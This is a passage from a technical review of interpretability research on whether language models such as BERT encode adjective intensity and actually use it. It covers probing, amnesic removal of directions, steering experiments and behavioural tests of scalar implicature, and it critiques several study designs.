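Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They selected 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense from a standard dataset of 392,702. Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a model choose an answer. They made one similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples in which the property varied.

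The probes found the properties almost equally well whether or not the properties had varied in training. Across four models and three properties, the probes scored 73 to 83 percent when the property had varied and 72 to 83 percent when it had not. Guessing would score 50 percent. The largest drop was 2.6 percentage points.

Much of the information came from the static embeddings the models started with. When one model started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent. But even models that started from random vectors encoded tense about equally well whether or not tense varied in their training data.

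The program that selected the sentences matched existing tense labels only 89 percent of the time, so some other tenses probably remained in the data. An artificial task avoids this problem. Models had to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance, though models with smaller vectors retained less of this information.

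None of these models was a transformer, but the result suggests how BERT could encode intensity without using it. Static embeddings already rank adjectives by intensity fairly well, so BERT's layers might simply carry intensity along with the word's identity. But BERT could plausibly use intensity too, since it would help a language model predict the word after "good but not".

### Removing a property

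To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it from the vectors and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with the smaller BERT model:

1. Collect BERT's final vectors for words labelled with a property, such as their part of speech.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels.
3. Remove the directions that the classifier uses. For one direction w of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (h · w)w.
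4. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until the classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction step and measure its accuracy.
6. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

The last two columns of the table give BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94 percent before any removal. The accuracy was this high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

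| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
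| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end with accuracy well above the 59 percent that always guessing the most common label would achieve. Removing this information didn't hurt BERT's predictions, so its final prediction step apparently doesn't use it. Earlier layers may still have used it.

Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance for word prediction (p = 0.87). But with only six properties, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the two phrase boundaries are better evidence than the lack of a significant correlation.

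BERT initially predicted 57.0 percent of hidden words correctly. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered this to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6 percent. The drop varied greatly by part of speech. Accuracy fell from 78.0 to 4.3 percent on conjunctions, but only from 46.4 to 34.6 percent on adjectives.

### Which layers matter

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers and let BERT continue from there. With the words visible, probes could read parts of speech from every layer with over 80 percent accuracy. But removing part-of-speech information hurt word prediction most at layer 11, where it fell by 41 points. This conflicts with the pipeline claim, which places parts of speech in the early layers. With the words hidden, removal hurt prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read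 parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers.

The damage from removing information at a layer does not exactly measure that layer's importance, because later layers can restore the information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. After removal from the upper layers, the probes fell short by 17 to 46 points. Layer 11 may therefore seem important partly because BERT has only one layer left to recover the information.

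The same could happen with intensity. Probes rank adjectives best in the upper half of BERT, but removing the intensity direction there might have no effect, or might have a large effect only because too few layers remain to rebuild it.

### What else removal deletes

Removing hundreds of directions from a vector of 768 numbers deletes much more than one property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with visible words and found that random removal did more damage than the original method in two of them. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per label: the average vector of the words with that label minus the average of all the others. The table gives word-prediction accuracy in percent.

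| Property | Original method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

With mean projection, all three properties still matter, but much less than they appeared to in the 2020 results. Removing grammatical relations causes a drop of 15 points instead of 87. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, gave similar results.

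Even here, the comparison with random directions is not entirely fair, because some of the extra damage could come from the size of the change. Differences between averages tend to lie along directions where the vectors vary a lot, so removing those directions changes the vectors more than removing random ones. In the version with hidden words, the average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.81 after removing the 41 directions for grammatical relations, and 0.97 after removing 41 random directions.

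Removing a property also deletes anything that correlates with it, so removing the intensity direction could also delete information about rarity. Elazar and colleagues check for this by giving the model the correct labels again and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the method had removed other useful information in the second case. Recovery doesn't prove the removal was precise, since the retrained step may use the labels to make up for other losses. Both methods also miss information that only a nonlinear probe could read.

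### Reading directions and steering directions

Instead of removing a direction, researchers can steer the model by adding the direction to its vectors while it runs and seeing how the output changes. If the model uses the direction a probe finds, adding it should change the corresponding property in the output. Researchers have recently found that the best direction for reading a property is often not the best one for changing it.

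For example, suppose each adjective's vector is (s + n, n), where s is its intensity and n is its formality. Strong words have s = 2, mild words have s = 0, and formality has the same distribution in both groups. The average difference between the groups is then (2, 0). But the best read-out has direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels formality and leaves s. Adding (1, −1) to a vector would also change the second number, which is the same on average for strong and mild words.

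Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the averages of two groups, such as positive and negative reviews, Σ is the covariance within the groups, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for variation within the groups, as in the step from (2, 0) to (1, −1). As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain mean difference. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the steering strength for each so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

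The best probes used a fairly small λ and scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same texts.

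The intensity direction is a mean difference, so it may be reasonable to use for an intervention even where a corrected score would rank adjectives better. Shafran and Geva also found that mean differences affect the output more than trained probes do. When they restricted probes to the directions a model is sensitive to, steering improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

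But they also found that the most effective direction for a concept changes with the text. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept in two different texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. An intensity direction averaged over many sentences could therefore have a weak effect in a particular sentence even if the model uses intensity there. Steering also mostly raises the probability of words that are already likely. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the added probability went to the most likely 2.5 percent of tokens.

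Other studies have mixed results. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a direction in Gemma that shows whether an earlier gain or loss has been realised but doesn't reliably change the model's choices about risk. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) finds no relationship between probe accuracy and steering effect, though across only four cases. In contrast, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a direction learned for correctness changed the answers of six models. In Qwen2-7B, the effect was 9.1 percentage points, and control directions had no significant effect.

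The closest precedent for intensity is a study of another graded property, verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) changed the value of verb bias in vectors extracted from language models, then steered the models with the edited vectors. This systematically shifted which structures the models preferred, so a model can use a graded property of a word as well as encode it.

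### Vectors the model never produces

A steered vector may be unlike any the model computes on its own. Suppose the model's own vectors all lie within a circle of radius 5 around the origin, so that (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both possible. Combining the first number of (5, 0) with the second number of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which has length 7.1 and lies outside the circle. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common methods, including one that uses mean differences, produced vectors that departed from the model's natural ones.

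Steering can move a vector away from those the model produces on ordinary text. This is harmless if the departure doesn't affect later layers. It can mislead if it triggers computations that are inactive on ordinary text, because these might produce the expected output. Steering would then show that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) therefore compares straight-line steering with paths that stay among the vectors the model naturally produces.

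Steering along one scale can affect others. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering *piano* from *ugly* towards *beautiful* also makes a model likely to describe it as *soft*.

### A steering study of scalar words

*Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* comes closest to a steering test of scalar adjectives, but it doesn't test whether a model uses its information about them. It covers 121 pairs of weak and strong words, many of them adjectives, in four open models. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences. One set contains "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and two versions that replace *some* with *all* and *not all*.

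The study extracts a vector for each sentence from several layers. It subtracts the *all* vector from the *not all* vector to get a direction, and uses the same direction for every pair. It then adds a multiple α of this direction to the *some* vector. The study counts the implicature as drawn if the altered vector has a higher cosine similarity with *not all* than with *all*. The models never process the altered vectors, so the test measures the geometry of the vectors and not what the models would write.

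When the strength α was the same for every pair, the share of implicatures rose sharply, but its rank correlation with the pairs' original preferences was about zero (−0.02 to 0.05). When the strength varied between pairs, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.39. The study concludes that the models' representations encode the graded differences between scalar words.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the experimenter chose the strengths. Each pair has a grade from A to E, with the largest α for A and the smallest for E. The paper gives no rule for assigning the grades. They largely follow the order in which the paper lists the pairs from four studies of human readers, so they probably reflect how often people draw each inference. Some grades don't fit that explanation, though. For example, *warm* and *hot* are in grade B, which gets the second-largest strength, even though the paper names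 *warm* as a word that rarely suggests *not hot*.

A larger α can produce more implicatures by arithmetic alone. In an invented example, let *all* be (1, 0), *not all* (0, 1) and *some* (0.9, 0.3), so the direction from *all* to *not all* is (−1, 1). With α = 0.2, *some* moves to (0.7, 0.5), which is still closer to *all*. With α = 0.4, it moves to (0.5, 0.7), which is closer to *not all*. The answer changes at α = 0.3, whatever the vectors represent. The shared direction may also mostly represent the word *not*, which occurs only in the *not all* sentences.

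The results by grade support this explanation. The table gives the average increase in the share of implicatures for two of the models.

| Grade | LLaMA3, same strength | LLaMA3, strength by grade | OLMo, same strength | OLMo, strength by grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
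| E | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

When the strength is the same for every grade, grade E responds most in all four models, although it should respond least. The response declines from A to E, as expected, only when the strength declines too.

The correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 are also weak evidence. The paper describes them in two ways: as comparing each pair's preference before and after steering, and as showing that the response rises with the grade. The first description is more likely to be correct, because the steep decline in the table would normally give a much higher correlation with grade. But weak steering would preserve some of the pairs' original order just by leaving many of them close to where they started, while uniform steering pushes nearly all of them towards the maximum and so preserves little of it.

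A fairer analysis would ignore the grades and find the smallest α at which each pair changes from *all* to *not all*. If pairs that people interpret more strongly needed less steering, the geometry would contain some information about scalar diversity. Shuffling the grades among the pairs would show how much of the published pattern comes from the steering strengths alone.

### A removal test for "good but not great"

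None of these studies shows whether a model uses its intensity direction. Comparing "good but not great" with "great but not good" could test this directly. A model that uses intensity should give the first phrase a higher probability, and removing the intensity direction should reduce the difference.

The test could use a left-to-right model, which assigns a probability to any phrase. The researcher would first compute the direction from other half-scales, in sentences such as "The view was gorgeous", and check that it ranks new adjectives correctly. The advantage of the sensible order is

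A = log P("good but not great") − log P("great but not good")

Both phrases contain the same words, so the words' overall frequencies largely cancel. But people might simply tend to put *good* before *great*. A second phrase, in which the stronger word should come first, corrects for this:

B = log P("not good, just great") − log P("not great, just good")

A should be positive and B negative. A general tendency to put *good* first raises both equally, so it cancels in A − B. For example, if A is 3 and B is −1, the difference is 4. If both become 1 after the removal, the difference is 0 and only the general tendency is left.

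"Good but not great" is so common that a model may have memorised it. The test should therefore include many pairs that, like most pairs in CROWD, never occur in such phrases in Google's counts.

To remove the direction, the researcher could use a formula from *Steering the Language Axis* (2026):

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d)d

Here d is the intensity direction scaled to length 1, and μ is the average vector. The formula gives every word the average intensity instead of zero, which should keep the vectors closer to their natural range. In the invented example, *pretty* (4, 1), *beautiful* (4, 2) and *gorgeous* (4, 4) would all become (4, 2.33).

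The removal should cover every layer and every token from the first adjective onward, since later layers could otherwise rebuild the information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction from all layers. The removal should also include the final vector. When the model predicts the word after "good but not", *great* isn't yet in its input, so it can give a stronger word a higher probability only through the match between its final vector and the output weights for each word.

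Several controls would show whether a smaller A − B really comes from losing intensity:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Remove directions made by swapping the strong and mild labels on half of the half-scales, choosing ones that change the vectors equally | Whether any similar removal would do the same damage |
| Remove an intensity direction from half-scales matched so that frequency cancels | Whether rarity explains the effect |
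| Compare "an animal but not a dog" with "a dog but not an animal" | Whether the removal damages *but not* in general |
| Measure predictions on ordinary text | Whether the model has become worse overall |

If A − B falls much further than in the controls, the model uses information along the direction to order the two words. The uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole half-scales instead of single pairs.

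If A − B hardly changes, the model might still use intensity in another form. The researcher should then check whether a new probe can rank the adjectives after the removal. If it can, the researcher could use LEACE to remove the remaining linear information and repeat the test.

A stricter version would swap the intensities instead of deleting them. The vector for *good* would get the value that *great* normally has along the direction, and vice versa. If the model uses that value, "great but not good" should become more likely relative to "good but not great". Each value would stay within the natural range, though the model might never produce that value in combination with the rest of the vector.

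## Do models apply adjective intensity in the text they read and write?

A model's vectors may encode that *great* is stronger than *good*, but the model may still get the order wrong when it reads or writes. Behavioural tests check for this using only the model's output, such as the probability it gives a phrase or its answer to a question, so they also work on models whose layers outsiders can't inspect.

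### "Good but not awesome"

Lin and colleagues took the pairs in the three adjective datasets and put each into a phrase in both orders, such as "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good". A model passes if the correct order has the lower perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i. For BERT and RoBERTa, the team hid one token at a time and used the probability of the hidden token given all the others. Both orders contain the same words, so the model gives a higher probability to the phrase with the lower perplexity.

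The team tried 34 templates taken from de Melo and Bansal's phrase patterns, 22 with the weaker word first and 12 with the stronger first. They couldn't get probabilities from GPT-4, so they asked it which of the two phrases was more natural and let it answer "none" if both were equally unnatural.

The table gives pairwise accuracy with the best template for each dataset. The figures in brackets use a template chosen on the other two datasets. Falcon is a left-to-right model, and Google trained the Flan-T5 models to follow instructions.

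| Model | DEMELO | CROWD | WILKINSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.569 (0.546) | 0.539 (0.509) | 0.770 (0.623) |
| BERT-large | 0.569 (0.529) | 0.558 (0.518) | 0.738 (0.738) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.524 (0.513) | 0.585 (0.555) | 0.754 (0.721) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.452 (0.451) | 0.567 (0.567) | 0.623 (0.607) |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.684 (0.648) | 0.621 (0.612) | 0.869 (0.754) |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.633 (0.564) | 0.655 (0.582) | 0.787 (0.770) |
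| GPT-4 | 0.666 | 0.739 | 0.852 |

When researchers rank the adjectives by BERT-base's vectors, the ordering scores 0.735 on CROWD, about what GPT-4 achieves by answering questions. BERT-base does much worse here, so its predictions barely reflect the ordering that researchers can recover from its vectors.

GPT-4's scores date from 2023, and no study appears to have repeated this test on the leading models since. GPT-4 also had an advantage over the others in the table because it could declare a tie. The others were scored by perplexity, and two perplexities, like two cosines, are almost never equal.

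### Why prompts score lower than vectors

One explanation from Lin and colleagues is that the vector read-out uses the best layer, while a prompt depends on what reaches the output. This effect is too small to explain the gap. On CROWD, BERT-base gets about 65 more pairs right with vectors than with prompts, but picking the best of 12 equally good layers would add only about 14.

The prompt test also involves choosing the best option, here from a larger set of 34 templates. If every template ordered the WILKINSON pairs at random, the best would still score about 0.63 on average. When the template is chosen on the other datasets, BERT-base drops from 47 of 61 pairs correct to 38. Selection therefore makes the gap between prompts and vectors look smaller than it is.

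Their other two explanations are more plausible. The phrases may be too rare in the training text for a model to learn how they are normally used, or the model may be unable to apply what it has learned about two words inside a construction like "not just X but Y". The large effect of the template is consistent with both explanations.

The read-out also has an advantage over the prompt, because it uses human labels from other half-scales to determine which direction means greater intensity. A fairer comparison would include a few correctly ordered phrases from other half-scales in the prompt.

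Lin and colleagues argue that prompts can still rank closed models against each other, because prompts and vectors rank the open models similarly. The evidence for this is weak because they could compare only four models, and RoBERTa-large ranked first on CROWD with prompts but third with vectors from sentences.

In a second prompt test, the models had to supply a stronger word to complete phrases such as "warm, if not". An answer counted as correct if any of the five most likely words was on the same half-scale. GPT-4 succeeded on 54 percent of DEMELO but only 27 percent of CROWD. These scores probably underestimate the models, because a sensible completion such as *scorching* counts as wrong if the dataset doesn't list it.

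### The Adjective Scale Probe

Liu, Xiang and Ding (2023), in *Adjective Scale Probe*, built eight tests of the conclusions that a reader can draw from adjectives:

| Test | What a model has to recognise |
|---|---|
| Degree ordering | *Gigantic* entails *big*, but not the reverse |
| Dimension mismatch | A big rod need not be an excellent one |
| Argument mismatch | The size of the rod says nothing about the size of the pole |
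| Booster | A big rod need not be very big |
| Diminisher | Words such as *relatively* weaken an adjective |
| Negation | A rod that is not small need not be big |
| Comparative | A rod that is bigger than another need not be big |
| Superlative | Which rod is the biggest depends on the group |

Each test has a second version with numbers. For example, the model reads "A 120 cm rod is long. A 80 cm rod is short." and judges whether rods of 40 other lengths are long. Gao and colleagues later used the same design with plants.

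The team tested BERT and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, after training both on MNLI, a large general dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested two versions of T0, a model that follows instructions and had no training on such tasks. On most tests, the models did worse than they would have by always giving the more common answer. In the version without numbers, no model beat that baseline by more than about 10 percent.

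All the models tended to wrongly accept that a big rod is gigantic, that a big rod is very big, and that a rod that isn't small is big. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which BERT trained on MNLI similarly treated scalar adjectives as synonyms regardless of their intensity. In the version with numbers, most models accepted little beyond the exact length in the text, while people readily judged anything above 120 cm to be long.

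Liu and colleagues then trained BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 examples from the first three tests. They held back half the adjectives and, for the numerical version, one of four dimensions (length, mass, price or temperature) and all values between 80 and 120. After training, the models ordered the held-back adjectives with almost 100 percent accuracy. In the numerical version, DeBERTa generalised better than BERT. It also improved on some tests it hadn't trained on, and its larger version responded to *very*, *relatively* and *not* in much the same way as people.

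### Prior knowledge or quick learning?

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that DeBERTa probably learned about degrees in pretraining and needed examples only to apply what it had learned. The result on new adjectives supports this interpretation, because learning that *big* doesn't entail *gigantic* doesn't show whether *warm* or *scalding* is stronger. That information must come from pretraining.

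Word frequency could explain some of the models' accuracy. A model might learn to answer "no" whenever the second sentence contains the rarer adjective. But in about a quarter of half-scales the strongest word isn't the rarer one, so this shortcut would give well under 100 percent accuracy unless the test pairs were unusually easy. Liu and colleagues also report control experiments that they believe rule out superficial shortcuts.

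The numerical results are harder to interpret. DeBERTa grew gradually more likely to call a rod long as its length rose from 80 to 120 cm, as people do. But its training examples had the answer "no" below 80 cm and "yes" above 120 cm, and any smooth function fitted to them would rise in between. The model's response to *very* is better evidence of prior knowledge, because those examples included no boosters.

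Other results suggest that the models learned a narrow rule. In the version without numbers, they still failed the five tests left out of training. They had learned that a rod can be big without being gigantic, but not that it can be big without being very big. A model that understood degree in general should have got both right.

Reversing the labels would help show whether pretraining teaches a model only which adjective is stronger, or also that the stronger one entails the weaker. Researchers could train one copy of the model on the rule that *gigantic* entails *big* and another on the rule that *big* entails *gigantic*, then test both on new adjectives. If both copies generalised equally well from equally few examples, pretraining would have taught the model the order of the adjectives but not the direction of entailment. If the correct rule was much easier to learn, pretraining probably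 taught the model something about the direction too.

### Adverbs of degree

Adverbs such as *slightly*, *very* and *completely* adjust the intensity of the adjectives they modify. Lorge and Pierrehumbert hid adverbs in 960 items from Reddit posts and checked whether BERT and RoBERTa gave the original word a higher probability than *not*. Using *not* would usually contradict what the writer meant. For adverbs of degree, RoBERTa preferred the original word 67 percent of the time and BERT-large 53 percent. With only the adjective as context, these figures fell to 29 and 22 percent. The surrounding text helped, but even with it the models often gave *not* the higher probability.

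Their second test used sentences such as "If it is often special, then it is at least [blank] special", where *sometimes* is correct and *always* is not. Across adverbs of degree, frequency and probability, BERT-large was right 35 percent of the time and RoBERTa 42 percent. Many of the wrong answers were negations, and when the researchers ignored those and took the next suitable word, both models were right 88 percent of the time.

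That jump probably doesn't show that the models understand the scale. *Very* and *always* are among the most frequent adverbs and also near the top of their scales, so a model that tends to pick common words will often be right when the blank needs a stronger adverb. Accuracy was also higher when the blank needed a stronger word than when it needed a weaker one, although both versions test the same logic.

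RoBERTa did better than BERT-large on both behavioural tests, although it had done worse when the researchers used the models' vectors to rank the adverbs. Poor results from a model's vectors are therefore not a good reason to expect it to do poorly on behavioural tests.

### "Let alone" and "not to mention"

Some constructions imply an order between two things. For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that a huge rock is harder to lift. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on *let alone*, *much less*, *not to mention* and *never mind*, using adjectives from four of Wilkinson and Oates's scales.

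After each sentence, they compared two continuations, one stating that lifting the tiny rock is easier and one that it is harder. Any model that knows about rocks should prefer *easier*, so they measured how much the construction adds to that preference. For a first sentence S,

Δ(S) = surprise(harder | S) − surprise(easier | S)

where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability. A model gets an item right if Δ is larger after *let alone* than after a plain *or*. In an invented example, the surprises are 12 and 10 after *or*, so Δ is 2. If they are 13 and 9.5 after *let alone*, Δ rises to 3.5 and the model passes.

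Nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance, although even very small ones handled the grammar of the constructions correctly. A few models of about 400 million parameters or more scored above 90 percent. Both BERT models are below that size, so these results support Lin and colleagues' suggestion that small models encode information about adjectives that they can't apply inside a construction.

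The strongest result came from sentences that conflict with common sense, such as "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one". The "let alone" construction implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12b, a left-to-right model with 12 billion parameters, shifted its predictions towards that conclusion, so it was using the construction and not just its knowledge of rocks. It learned to do this much later in training than it learned the construction's grammar.

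*Tiny* and *huge* are opposites, though, so the example tests whether a model can tell one end of a scale from the other. A model could pass without distinguishing *big* from *huge*.

### Inferring "not excellent" from "good"

Knowing that *excellent* is stronger than *good* isn't enough to tell whether a speaker who says *good* means *not excellent*. Lin and colleagues tested this with 152 items from three studies, each judged by about 40 people. In one item, Mary says a problem is hard, and participants judged whether she thinks it is not unsolvable. For 37 of the 152 items, at least half of the participants inferred that the speaker was ruling out the stronger adjective.

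The table gives macro F1, the average of the F-scores for "yes" and "no". The baseline is a logistic regression on how predictable the stronger word is in context.

| Model | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.816 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.779 |
| Baseline | 0.709 |
| GPT-4 | 0.695 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.464 |

GPT-4 answered "no" to at least 90 percent of the items. With at most 15 "yes" answers, it missed at least 22 of the 37 inferences that most people drew. When the researchers let it explain its answer, it wrote that *likely* suggests a high probability but doesn't rule out certainty. That is logically correct, so GPT-4 seems to have had the order of the words right but to have answered whether one word strictly rules out the other, which is a stricter question than the one people answered.

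The ranking depends partly on how the team converted probabilities into answers. They tried three methods for the open models and reported the best. With the simplest one, Flan-T5-xl averages 0.695, the same as GPT-4, while Flan-T5-xxl stays at 0.812. Falcon's scores with that method are exactly those of a model that always answers "no".

Lin and colleagues conclude that good knowledge of word meaning doesn't guarantee human-like inference. People also consider politeness, the situation and how often speakers use the weaker word to exclude the stronger one. Consistent with this conclusion, GPT-4 ordered adjectives better than Flan-T5-xxl on all three datasets but matched people's inferences less well.

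Results can depend as much on how a model is asked as on which model is tested. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested Flan-T5 and Qwen2 on 60 scales with 100 sentences each. One method compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The other asked the model which conclusion follows. Correlations between the two methods were mostly only 0.10 to 0.25. Qwen2 scored very low on the probability comparison but often close to perfect when it had to choose between two numbered options.

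Both extreme scores may come from the test design. A sentence with an extra *not* tends to be less probable whatever it means, which lowers the first score. As the paper describes the choice task, "not excellent" is always option 1, so a model biased toward answering "1" would score high even if it didn't understand implicature.

### Newer models

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to distrust high scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B identified every implicature from *some* to *not all* even when the researchers removed the sentence containing *some*. On implicatures from invented conversations, the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 0.81, while people scored 0.91.

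Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of reasoning in 40 open and seven closed models and recorded how often each drew an implicature. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, from little or no reasoning to the most reasoning.

| Model | *Some* to *not all* | Scales such as *good* and *excellent* |
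|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | +4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −32.9 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +20.8 |

Reasoning made most models read *some* more literally, but it led many of the stronger ones to draw more inferences from words like *good*. The answer format matters here too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose from three options instead of answering yes or no, reasoning made it slightly less likely to draw the inference from *some*.

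People reject most of the inferences on the adjective scales, so a model whose rate rises by 41.7 points could be moving away from human usage rather than improving. Researchers would have to compare the models' rates with people's on each scale to find out, which can't be done from the averages.

Kou and colleagues also tested the OLMo-3 model at different stages of its training. Without any reasoning, the base version drew the inference on 39.5 percent of the adjective and similar scales. After fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, the model did so on 5.3 percent. Fine-tuning probably changed how the model uses the information that *excellent* is stronger than *good*, rather than erasing that information.

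### From words to numbers

Tabach tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 distinguishes between degree words when it has to act on them. The model received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the share of time with a software tool. The experiment used ten words, from *slightly* to *drastically*, and 6,620 runs.

The best-known result comes from 300 of those runs, in which the model wasn't given the current share and its output was least random. The ten words produced only five different medians. *Slightly*, *marginally*, *somewhat* and *mildly* all gave 50 percent, *moderately* gave 45, and *dramatically* and *drastically* gave 70.

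The model may still be able to tell the words apart. "Slightly more" has no definite answer if the starting point is unknown, and 50 percent may be the model's default for any request to increase something. Tabach didn't test an instruction without a degree word, which would have shown whether it is. When the model was given a current share between 0 and 10 percent, its choices followed the expected order closely (Spearman's rho above 0.91). When the current share was 75 percent, the median choice was 80 percent for all ten words.

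The model behaved less predictably near the limit. When the share started at 89 percent, the model always raised it slightly for weak words, but left it unchanged in all 30 runs for *considerably*, *substantially* and *significantly*. *Dramatically* led to a change once in 30 runs and *drastically* 28 times, although Tabach had placed both words at the same level. Without results from people, we cannot tell how much of this is unusual.

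Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, compared Llama 3.3 70B with 108 people. Both read sentences with *even* or *only* about someone doing a task, such as baking a cake, and rated that person's ability from 1 to 5. People's average ratings were 2.07 for *even* and 4.31 for *only*. The model's were 1.41 and 5.00, a larger difference in the same direction.

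The model gave every sentence containing the word *only* a rating of 5 in every run, and making its output more random barely changed this. This uniformity is a serious problem for studying scalar diversity, because the human rate for a scale reflects disagreement between people. If 40 percent of people infer *not excellent* from *good*, a model that gives the same answer in every run will have a rate of either 0 or 100 percent, even if it represents the strength of both words perfectly.

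### What a mismatch can mean

When a model's vectors order adjectives correctly by intensity but its answers don't, the model may lack only the rule for the task. Researchers can test this by adding a few worked examples with other adjectives to the prompt. If the prompted score rises to match the score from the vectors, the information was already available to the output. Otherwise, the information may never reach the output in a usable form, or the vector score may depend partly on the labels researchers used to read out the order.

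If the model instead behaves well but the read-out is poor, it may store intensity in a form that a single direction misses, or work it out only when both words are in the text. Its behaviour may also rely on a shortcut. Pairs in which the stronger word is the more common one can help distinguish these explanations, as they do for the vectors.

Average scores hide much of this, so results for each pair would be the most useful data. On WILKINSON, BERT-base gets six pairs wrong when tested with vectors from sentences and 23 wrong when tested with prompts that use a template chosen elsewhere, so its vectors correctly order at least 17 pairs that its predictions get wrong. If different templates fail on different pairs among these, the wording is the likely cause. If the same pairs fail with every template, BERT probably doesn't use the intensity order of those words when it predicts text.

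## How do these findings compare with other directions found in language models?

Researchers have found directions in language models for many properties besides intensity, including gender, truthfulness, political leaning and emotion. Much of this work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in their vector space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, 596 of them from 2024 and 2025.

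### Four claims about a direction

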